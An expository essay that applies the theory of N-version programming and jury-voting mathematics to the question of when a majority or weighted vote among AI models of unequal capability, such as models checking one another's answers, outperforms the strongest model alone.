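# Cross-checking among AI models of unequal capability, and the equal-quality assumption of N-version programming

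## N-version programming and its assumption of comparable versions

N-version programming is a method for building software that keeps working when one of its programs contains a mistake. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. Each program is called a version, and N is the number of versions. A computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a separate program called the voter compares their outputs and passes on the answer that most of them gave. Work on the method began in 1975 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis wrote the first papers on it, in 1977 and 1978. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) lists the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 and several railway signalling systems among the users of this kind of software.

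It is easy to set up the same arrangement with AI models, either by putting one question to models from several developers and taking the answer that most of them give, or by having one model check another. But AI models differ in ability, and if each model gets one vote, two weaker models can overrule a stronger one. Anyone applying results from N-version programming to AI models therefore needs to know whether those results hold only for versions of about the same quality. The people who devised the method and those who later modelled it give different answers.

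### One specification, several teams

In hardware, an identical spare can take over when a component burns out. This works because parts wear out at different times, so the copies seldom fail together. Identical copies of a program do not offer this protection, because an input that exposes a mistake in one copy exposes it in all of them. For this reason Avizienis, in *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995), wanted every version built separately. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity more generally as a protection against uncertainty that engineers use more when they know less and when the consequences of failure are more serious.

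Under the procedure Avizienis laid down, the specification must state completely what the program has to do while leaving the teams as free as possible to decide how. It must also set the points during the run at which the versions' results are compared, the voter's decision rule, and what happens if the versions disagree. The teams may not discuss technical work with each other. They sit in widely separated offices, use different computers and lock their documents away. A coordinating team answers their questions about the specification and records every exchange, so that if two versions share a mistake, someone can trace how it passed from one team to the other. Managers can also impose differences deliberately, for instance by giving each team a different programming language.

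N-version programming assumes that if teams work independently, their faults will rarely cause similar errors at the same comparison point in two or more versions. Avizienis called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach in a 1985 paper. Knight and Leveson quoted the passage in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) and objected that an experiment cannot test a "low probability" with no number attached. Their own experiment, with 27 versions, had tested and rejected a more precise claim that some engineers were already relying on, that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Under independence, the share of inputs on which two versions both fail equals the product of their separate failure rates.

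### Failure, agreement and the majority vote

A program's failure rate is the probability that it will get its next input wrong. A program that gets an input wrong today will get the same input wrong tomorrow, so Littlewood and colleagues attribute the randomness to the inputs. Nobody can predict whether the next input from the outside world will be one on which the program fails. Experimenters estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of inputs they tried.

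A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) counted such failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched. If two versions give different wrong answers and a third is correct, no answer has a majority. Eckhardt and Lee cautiously assumed that in a critical application nothing else could take over at that moment.

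A majority vote counts each version equally and returns the answer that more than half of them give. Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 100, independently of one another. The vote can go wrong only when at least two versions fail on the same input. Any given pair does so on 1 input in 10,000, and there are three pairs, so the vote fails on about 3 inputs in 10,000, roughly thirty times less often than any single version.

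Larger groups gain more from voting, as long as each version is right more often than it is wrong. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, calculated the effect for a program with two possible outputs. If each version is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three versions and 96.7% with seven. If each version is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35.2% and 29.0%.

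The number of possible outputs matters because it affects how easily wrong answers agree. If a program can only answer yes or no, all versions that are wrong on an input give the same answer. If many answers are possible, the wrong versions may give different ones, so the correct answer can receive the most votes with less than half the total. McAllister and colleagues therefore proposed that the most common answer should win even without a majority. Under this rule, with r possible outputs and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, adding versions helps if each version is right more often than 1 time in r.

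They gave an example with five versions, each 95% reliable, and four possible outputs. A strict majority vote fails on 116 inputs in 100,000, and the most-common-answer rule fails on 6. This advantage depends on errors being scattered across different wrong outputs. When nearly all errors produced the same wrong output, the most-common-answer rule did no better than the strict majority, even with eleven possible outputs.

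### Equal versions in the requirements and in the models

The example of three versions used the same figure, 1 in 100, for all of them. Avizienis's 1995 procedure does not require equal reliability, and his stated aims do not include it. He required versions that carry out the same functions, stop at the same comparison points, come from isolated teams using a proven development method, and pass acceptance tests. His aims were to reduce oversights in development, remove the causes of shared faults, and make it unlikely that two versions produce similar errors at the same moment.

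The assumption of comparable versions is also absent from the statements by Avizienis and his former students that Knight and Leveson collected. One statement, from 1984, even expresses the hope that combining versions that had not undergone verification and validation testing might both lower costs and raise reliability. Four years later, however, Mark Joseph, a former UCLA student, criticized the Knight and Leveson experiment for imposing no development standards on its programmers and insisted that N-version programming "does not mean low quality versions". Joseph was asking for a minimum level of quality, which would still allow versions to differ widely.

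The assumption that all versions are equally reliable came from the mathematics. Independence does not require it, since one can multiply two different failure rates as easily as two identical ones. But the formulas for larger groups are much simpler when every version has the same reliability, and McAllister and colleagues said they made this assumption "for tractability". They expected the reliabilities of real software versions to vary around some average, and they ran simulations to find out what effect this variation would have.

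At a given average, spreading the reliabilities out made the voting system more reliable, so the formula that assumes equal versions underestimates how well it does. But one version could then be more reliable than the whole system. In one example, five versions averaged 95% reliability, ranging from 87.7% to 99.999%. A majority vote among them failed on about 47 inputs in 100,000, while the best version alone failed on 1. Removing the worst version increased the failures, because a majority of four still takes three votes. Removing the two worst reduced the failures to about 21 in 100,000. McAllister and colleagues concluded that anyone working with highly reliable versions should use a "well balanced set" of nearly equal reliability. This practical advice, drawn from a simulation ten years after Chen and Avizienis introduced the method, is the closest any of these authors comes to requiring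 equality.

Eckhardt and Lee made a weaker assumption, that each version is a random draw from the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Before anyone writes them, all versions therefore have the same chance of failing on any given input. The finished versions may still differ a good deal in reliability. In a toy example from Littlewood and colleagues, the population contains four possible programs, and there are five possible inputs, some far more common than others. Each program's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails, and the four rates are 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005. Two teams drawing from this population have the same expected failure rate, 0.0058, but one may end up with a program that fails seventeen times as often as the other's.

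The sampling assumption therefore allows for unequal versions, but it affects how the results should be read. Eckhardt and Lee compared several versions with a single version that was also drawn at random from the population, a point they repeated in their conclusions. If a project knew which of its versions was best and could run that one alone, voting would face a harder comparison. Littlewood and Miller later dropped even the assumption of equal prospects, giving each team its own population to represent different languages or methods.

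The voter also treats versions as equals, since a simple count gives a version that often fails the same vote as one that has never failed. Avizienis described the decision rule as generic, meaning that it checks the outputs for agreement and requires no knowledge of the application. McAllister and colleagues suggested that a future voter might give more weight to answers backed by the most reliable versions, an idea that other work pursued as maximum likelihood voting.

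### The acceptance test as an entry filter

In practice, builders used acceptance tests to narrow the differences in quality between versions before any vote. An acceptance test here is a check that a version must pass before it joins the group. In Avizienis's procedure, the coordinating team tests every version this way. Knight and Leveson's acceptance test ran each of their 27 programs on 200 typical inputs.

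A version that fails on 1 input in 20 has a chance of 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 25,000, of handling 200 randomly chosen inputs without a failure. A version that fails on 1 input in 100 passes about 13% of the time, and one that fails on 1 in 1,000 passes about 82% of the time. A test of this size therefore eliminates nearly all the very bad programs but does little to distinguish among the good ones. The experiment's results fit this. On a million further inputs, six of the accepted versions never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst version's rate was 0.009, about thirteen times the average.

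Joseph complained that 200 inputs were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that the programmers had already tested their own work and that the 200-input test was never part of the development process. They used it to make sure the programs were fit for the experiment, and kept it short so that it wouldn't filter out the faults they wanted to study.

A stricter filter is possible but requires much more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 inputs processed without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than 1 input in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, the number is 46,000. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as much testing, which must be done for every version.

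Engineers also use the term acceptance test for a check on a single output. Such tests are central to recovery blocks, a rival method from the same period. The system runs one program, tests its result, and runs an alternative only if the result fails. Avizienis pointed out that an acceptance test has to be designed afresh for each application, whereas a voter is general-purpose. Voting is attractive because nobody needs to specify in advance what an acceptable answer looks like. But when one version's output differs from the others, counting votes alone can't show whether that version is the worst of the group or the best.

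Each AI developer, by contrast, produces a lineage of models that share data, methods and staff, and releases them on its own schedule and for its own purposes. The lineages have no common specification, and no coordinating team rejects models that fall short of the others. A user can admit only models that reach a certain score on a test, but as with the 200 inputs, those that pass may still differ widely in capability. It is unclear how much a vote or a check by another model is worth when no step has made the models comparable.

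## How unequal the leading AI lineages are

In late 2026 the best public models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close in overall ability, and those of other developers are well behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests in four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives scores from October and November on the fifth version of this index. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.

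| Developer | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 46 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 32 |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra's 57, which puts OpenAI at 62. Google's 61 comes from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' page on Claude Fable 5.2, and Muse Wonder's 44 comes from the company's November article on Muse Ember, a cheaper Meta model. The 44 does not apply to Muse Wonder Full, a second model Meta introduced at the same time.

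Four points separate the top three developers. The fourth is 15 points below Google, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have about half of Anthropic's score. But the amount of computation a user pays for matters as much as the choice of developer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. That 23-point gap is larger than the 19-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A leading model run at low effort to save money may therefore be a worse checker than the best open-weight model.

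The order also changes quickly. In mid-July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third on an earlier version of the index, with 57 points, 3 behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. Moonshot's later fall is partly due to the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of the index to version 5, which has harder tests and more private questions, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

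Test makers look for questions that separate the leading models, since a question that every model answers correctly can't rank them. The physics test in version 5 began with 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The index therefore probably overstates the gap between models on ordinary work, where most models succeed.

The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had more unequal failure rates than Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult reasoning and knowledge questions. The worst program was right on 99.03% of inputs, less than one percentage point below the average, but it failed nearly fourteen times as often as the average program. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, a gap of 31 points, but Kimi K3.1 Pro failed about twice as often as Claude Opus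 5.5.

### From a lag in months to a difference in ability

The gap can also be measured by how long ago the leading models were at a trailing model's current level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a second index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different periods on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the day a public proprietary model first reached the same score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States, was 177 days behind. Several well-known open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they were released, and the lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

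The lag varies by subject. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

How much ability a lead of several months represents depends on how fast the leading models improve. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in 2025 and defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need far less time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon of the leading models doubles about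 every 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). For a lag of six months:

6 / 3.6 = 1.67 doublings, and 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2

The same formula gives a factor of 1.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag and 3.1 for Ergo's 177-day lag. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model was 27 hours, so a model six months behind would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours. This calculation takes the lag from one set of tests and the doubling time from another, so it is accurate only if an open-weight model that matches an older leader on Raschka's index also matches it on METR's long tasks.

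Converting a factor of 3.2 in task length into a difference in accuracy requires an assumption about how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model that completes 80% of tasks of some length completes 50% of tasks five times as long, so that its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. If every fivefold increase in length divides the odds by four, a 3.2-fold increase divides them by about 2.7. On tasks where the leader succeeds 50% of the time, the model six months behind succeeds 27% of the time. Where the leader succeeds 90% of the time, the trailing model succeeds 77% of the time, and where the leader succeeds 99% of the time, it succeeds 97% of the time. The same lag can therefore mean a gap of 23 percentage points or 2, depending on how hard the tasks are for the leader.

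METR's time horizon also covers a narrow range of work, mostly software tasks, and its 50% success rate is far too low for a component in a critical system. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. If it hasn't, a six-month lag makes less difference there.

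Checking another model's answer takes judgment, which is one of those other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge other models' work well.

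### Rankings that change with the task

Which of the top three developers' models is best depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many benchmarks. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models she tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

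A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two models' predecessors both scored 65%. That round had only 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, so a single task could move the average by several points. Still, the 17-point gap is far larger than the benchmark indices would suggest.

Other tests rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but rated it poorly in software engineering. The previous generation showed a similar pattern. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software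 engineering alone.

A model that is far behind overall can still score highest on a particular test. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. On a related test of scientific work, it scored 34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

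Amazon (2026) reported a similar split when it released Ergo. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 71% each. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, GPT-6 Astra 80.8% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%. There is reason for some caution about the exact figures, because Amazon chose these tasks itself and its own model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on them. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop on unfamiliar tasks matches what Artificial Analysis found when it switched to more private questions.

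Ranking the models by how often they guess gives yet another order. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model does not answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 59% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives a rate of 27% for a model from the start-up Thinking Machines that scores only 31 on the index. Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 50 on the index, guessed on just 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' October article on its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon.

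Inkling 2 Small answered 34% of the questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly, and declined the other 47%. In a vote, a wrong answer counts against the right one, so a weaker model that leaves the decision to the others when it is likely to be wrong may do less harm to the group than its overall score suggests.

### Models that developers have not released

These comparisons cover only public models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a developer runs a new model internally for two months before releasing it. At METR's doubling time, time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months, so even a rival whose public model equals the developer's public model would be checking a model stronger than its own. A checker already 93 days behind the public leader would trail the leader's internal model by a factor of about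 2.6, compared with 1.8 for the public one.

Outsiders have few ways to measure this gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Nobody outside the company can place its internal models on the public rankings that a user could consult to pick the strongest available checker.

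The gap may also grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, so a developer that keeps its best research model to itself could pull ahead of those without one. Even if everyone's progress sped up equally, the same lag in months would mean a larger difference in ability. If time horizons doubled every two months, a model six months behind would have one-eighth of the leader's time horizon.

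### No common specification and no entry test

Two versions of a program can differ in reliability, but both teams work from the same specification, which determines what counts as a failure. AI developers choose their own targets. Amazon, for instance, built Ergo for business software and automated office work. By Amazon's own figures, Ergo scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of office automation (70.0 to 69.5) but about a third as high on scientific work (21.3 to 61.2). It would be odd to call the low science score a defect in the same sense as a wrong output from a flight-control program, but it is a serious weakness for a user who wants Ergo to check scientific work.

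Testers partly fill this gap by deciding afterwards what a good model should be able to do, but they decide differently. Artificial Analysis gives science a quarter of its index. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of theirs because they wanted fields where the most advanced models would matter most. Hong and colleagues note that developers may also train their models for the tests. A specification would have told every developer in advance what to build, but a benchmark score shows only how well a model does on the tasks that one tester selected.

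AI models also have no equivalent of the acceptance test that each version had to pass before joining the group. Developers release weak models as well as strong ones, often on purpose, because many customers want a cheap one. A user who wants a minimum standard has to set it and find a trustworthy test. Mantell and Stewart reported that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. A standard based on the Intelligence Index would measure only capability, because none of its nine tests checks whether a model deceives its users.

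A strict standard leaves few lineages to choose from, a problem Knight and Leveson did not have with 27 accepted programs. Only three lineages in the table score at least 60. A group of five has to include Meta's Muse Wonder, which scores 44, 21 points below the leader, and a group of seven has to include a lineage that scores 32.

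## When a vote among unequal members beats the best one

A user who wants many lineages in one group has to admit models much weaker than the best one. At some point the best model would do better alone, and a short calculation shows where. Much of the mathematics comes from the study of juries and committees, which goes back to Condorcet's 1785 theorem on equally able, independent voters. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) collects later results, including several for voters of unequal ability. These results also apply to programs and AI models that meet the same conditions.

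### One leader and two trailing members

Consider a leader that is right with probability p and two trailing members that are each right with probability q. The question has two possible answers, and the three members' errors are independent. When both trailing members are right, which happens with probability q², the majority is right whatever the leader answers. When exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), the leader casts the deciding vote and is right with probability p. When both are wrong, so is the majority. The majority is therefore right with probability

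q² + 2pq(1 − q)

Subtracting p gives the gain from voting:

q²(1 − p) − p(1 − q)²

The first term is the probability that both trailing members are right and the leader is wrong, so that the vote rescues the group. The second is the probability that both are wrong and the leader is right, so that the vote does harm. On all other questions the vote agrees with the leader. The gain is positive only if

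p/(1 − p) < (q/(1 − q))²

The left side is the odds that the leader is right, and the right side is the square of the odds for one trailing member. A member that is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so adding two of them improves on any leader whose odds are below 9 to 1. A leader that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and voting with two 75% members lowers accuracy to 91.9%, because the vote corrects the leader on 2.8% of questions but overrules a correct answer on 5.9%.

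The table shows how accurate the leader must be to break even. A leader above this level does better alone.

| Accuracy of each trailing member | Break-even accuracy of the leader | Leader's failure rate at break-even | Trailing member's failure rate divided by the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 1 in 3.25 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 90.0% | 1 in 10 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 1 in 82 | 8.2 |
| 99% | 99.99% | about 1 in 9,800 | 98 |
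| 99.9% | 99.9999% | about 1 in 998,000 | 998 |

When members are very reliable, voting with two others hurts the leader only if its failure rate is below roughly the square of theirs. Two members that each fail on 1 question in 1,000 fail together on only 1 in a million, so the leader would have to fail less often than that. On hard tasks, a modest gap is enough for voting to hurt. Two members with 60% accuracy are both wrong on 16% of questions, and a leader with 70% accuracy does slightly better alone than by voting with them.

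This explains why large differences between programs can be harmless when smaller differences between AI models are not. If failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been independent, a vote among one program with the average failure rate and two as bad as the worst would have failed on about 9 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for the average program alone. But where the weaker members are right 60% of the time, a leader with half their failure rate does better alone than in a vote with them.

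The six-month lag between lineages also means that a vote beats the leader on easy tasks but does worse than the leader on hard ones. By the rough conversion used earlier, the lag divides a model's odds of success by about 2.7. Two trailing models therefore improve on the leader only if the leader's odds exceed 2.7², or about 7.3 to 1, which means an accuracy above 88%. When the leader is right 99% of the time, the vote is right about 99.9% of the time. When the leader is right 80% of the time, the trailing models are right about 60% of the time and the vote about 74%.

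The result changes if two members are equally good and only one is weaker. If the two are each right with probability p and the third with probability q, the majority is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is greater than p whenever q is above one half. The weaker member decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, and it then does better than a coin flip. Two members at 95% and one at 75% reach 97.4%. Whether a vote among three beats the best member therefore depends heavily on whether the best member has a close rival.

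Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, extended the three-member condition to larger groups. They proved that adding two members to an odd-sized group makes its majority more reliable if the product of the new members' odds of being right exceeds the odds of the best existing member. For example, adding members who are right 60% and 65% of the time improves any odd-sized group whose members are all right 70% of the time, although it lowers the average ability. The product of the new members' odds is 2.8, while each existing member's odds are 2.3.

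### When the trailing members make the same mistakes

All of this assumed independent errors. Let r be the error correlation between the two trailing members, measured so that r is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. The leader's errors are still independent of both. The probability that both trailing members are right rises to q² + rq(1 − q), and the probability that exactly one is right falls to 2q(1 − q)(1 − r). The vote is now right with probability

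q² + rq(1 − q) + 2pq(1 − q)(1 − r)

When a leader with 85% accuracy votes with two trailing members at 75%, the majority is right 88.1% of the time if the trailing members' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), three points better than the leader alone. At r = 0.5, it is right only 81.6% of the time. The gain disappears at about r = 0.24, when the trailing members are both wrong on 10.7% of questions instead of the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent. At r = 1, the two act as a single member with two votes, and the group's accuracy falls to their 75%.

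Correlation makes the pair agree more often on both right and wrong answers. At r = 0.5, each kind of agreement becomes 9.4 percentage points more common. Because the leader is right on 85% of questions, most of the extra agreement on wrong answers overturns a correct answer, while most of the extra agreement on right answers changes nothing. The share of questions where the vote corrects the leader's mistake rises from 8.4% to 9.8%, and the share where it overturns the leader's correct answer rises from 5.3% to 13.3%.

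The pair's agreement is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. When two independent members at 75% agree, the odds that they are right are 9 to 1. At r = 0.5 the odds fall to 4.2 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the leader's own answer, at 5.7 to 1. Choosing the two trailing members from different lineages may not be enough to keep r low, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found errors almost as correlated across model families as within them.

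If the leader also shares errors with the other members, the formula no longer holds, but the comparison behind it does. With two possible answers, voting beats the leader if and only if there are more questions where the leader is wrong and both trailing members are right than questions where the leader is right and both trailing members are wrong, whatever the correlations. If the trailing members fail on every question the leader fails on, the vote can't correct any of the leader's errors and can only add new ones. Anyone with a set of questions and known answers can count both kinds of case without estimating r.

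### Giving better members more weight

A majority vote throws away what the user knows about the members' accuracy. Suppose the two answers, yes and no, are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of error cost the same, and the members' errors are independent. Some members vote yes and the others no. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of this exact split is the product of p for every yes voter and 1 − p for every no voter. If the correct answer is no, the two factors change places. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds in favour of yes:

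(product of p/(1 − p) over the yes voters) / (product of p/(1 − p) over the no voters)

The group should answer yes when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is to give each member the weight log(p/(1 − p)) and choose the side with the larger total. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) established this rule for human groups. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the same proof for language models.

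In natural logarithms, a member with 60% accuracy has a log-odds weight of 0.41. The weight rises to 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. A member that only guesses has a weight of zero. Each member's weight depends on its own accuracy, not on the other members.

Shapley and Grofman considered a five-member group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best members gives an accuracy of 0.900. A majority vote gives only 0.877, because the three weak members can outvote the two strong ones. A weighted vote gives 0.927. The three weak members have a combined weight of 1.22, less than that of a single strong member, so they cannot change the result when the strong members agree. When the strong members disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the weak members decides, which is right 65% of the time. Deciding those cases by coin toss instead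 would give exactly 0.900.

The weights do not have to be exact, because the decision depends only on which combinations of members can outvote which others. In this group, weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same decision as the logarithms on every possible split. This helps because very high accuracies are hard to measure. A model that makes no mistakes on a short test has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives it an infinite weight, so no number of other models could overrule it. Designers of voters for N-version software face the same problem when they set weights from the versions' failure records.

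Under this rule, the leader alone decides when its weight exceeds the sum of all the others' weights. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the two weaker members' odds multiply to 1.8, below the leader's 2.3, so it is best to follow the leader. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, the product rises to 2.8, and it becomes best to use a simple majority, which lets the other two overrule the leader when they agree. The change looks abrupt because these are the only two options worth considering in a group of three.

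Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, calculated how often following the best member and simple majority voting are each the best rule when members' abilities are random. The log-odds weights are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, in which most members have little skill and a few have a lot. The probability that following the best member alone is optimal for a group of n is n/2^(n−1), which is 75% for three members and 31% for five. A simple majority is best in the remaining 25% of groups of three, but in only 1% of groups of five. Berend and Harmse, in *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993), had already found that following the best member is optimal far more often than majority rule.

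In 69% of Sapir's groups of five, consulting at least some of the other members is better than letting the leader decide alone. A common best rule there gives the leader two votes, the next three members one each, and the last member none, so the leader is overruled only when all three vote the other way. When accuracies instead fall evenly between 50% and 100%, this rule is most often the best, in 23% of groups, and following the leader comes second or close to it with 20%. Equal votes are best in 2%. When members are unequal and the user knows something about them, equal voting is nearly always the wrong choice, although these percentages do not measure how much accuracy it loses.

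Under the weighted rule, the number of weaker members needed to overrule a stronger one is the ratio of the stronger member's weight to a weaker member's, rounded up. Overruling a member at 95% takes three members at 75% or eight at 60%. Overruling one at 99% takes twelve members at 60%. These numbers are net, because each weaker member that votes with the stronger one cancels the vote of one that opposes it.

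Adding members can therefore make up for lower ability even in a simple majority vote, as Grofman and colleagues noted. The table shows the effect of adding independent members with 75% accuracy to a leader with 95% accuracy.

| Trailing members at 75% | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 6 | 95.6% | 97.2% |

Accuracy in the majority column falls before it rises, so a user who added two members and saw a drop might wrongly give up on larger groups. Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008) proved in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* that the leader alone, a majority of the top three, a majority of the top five and so on can rank in any order of accuracy, depending on the members' abilities. If the leader's weight grows from one vote to enough votes to decide everything, while the other members keep one vote each,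 the group's accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls, or moves in one direction throughout. Someone who does not trust the estimated accuracies could tune just the leader's weight on test questions.

The weighted vote in the table never does worse than the best member, but that result depends on the members' errors being independent. In an extreme example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so the best rule is to do the opposite of what they advise, and no set of weights can express that rule.

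For the ordinary case, in which some voters tend to err together, they suggest sorting the voters into blocs that should be nearly independent of one another, though members of the same bloc may share errors. The group finds the best way for each bloc to reach a decision, measures the bloc's accuracy, and weights it as a single voter. Several models from one lineage would naturally form a bloc. If two trailing models are each 75% accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, and they agree, their shared vote would count as odds of 4.2 to 1 that they are right, instead of the 9 to 1 that their separate weights imply.

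If one answer is more likely than the other before anyone votes, the logarithm of those odds must also be added to the sum, like an extra vote. For example, if 1 in 100 of the actions that a group of models checks is a violation, the starting odds count as much towards "no violation" as the vote of a member that is right 99% of the time. The models then need correspondingly strong agreement to conclude that an action is a violation.

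### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, members that are wrong may give different answers, so agreement is better evidence that an answer is right. Suppose there are m possible answers, and a member that errs is equally likely to pick any of the m − 1 wrong ones. The group takes any answer that two of its three members share and otherwise uses the leader's answer.

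When the two trailing members agree against the leader, there are two ways this could have come about that matter. Either both are right and the leader happened to pick any one of the wrong answers, or the leader is right and both trailing members picked the same wrong answer. The second requires one more coincidence, which has probability 1/(m − 1). The condition for the vote to beat the leader becomes

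p/(1 − p) < (m − 1)(q/(1 − q))²

With two possible answers, this is the same as the earlier condition. With four, two members at 75% improve on any leader below 96.4%, compared with 90% for two answers. If the leader is at 95%, adding their votes lowers accuracy to 91.9% on yes-or-no questions but raises it to 95.8% with four possible answers and 97.2% with ten.

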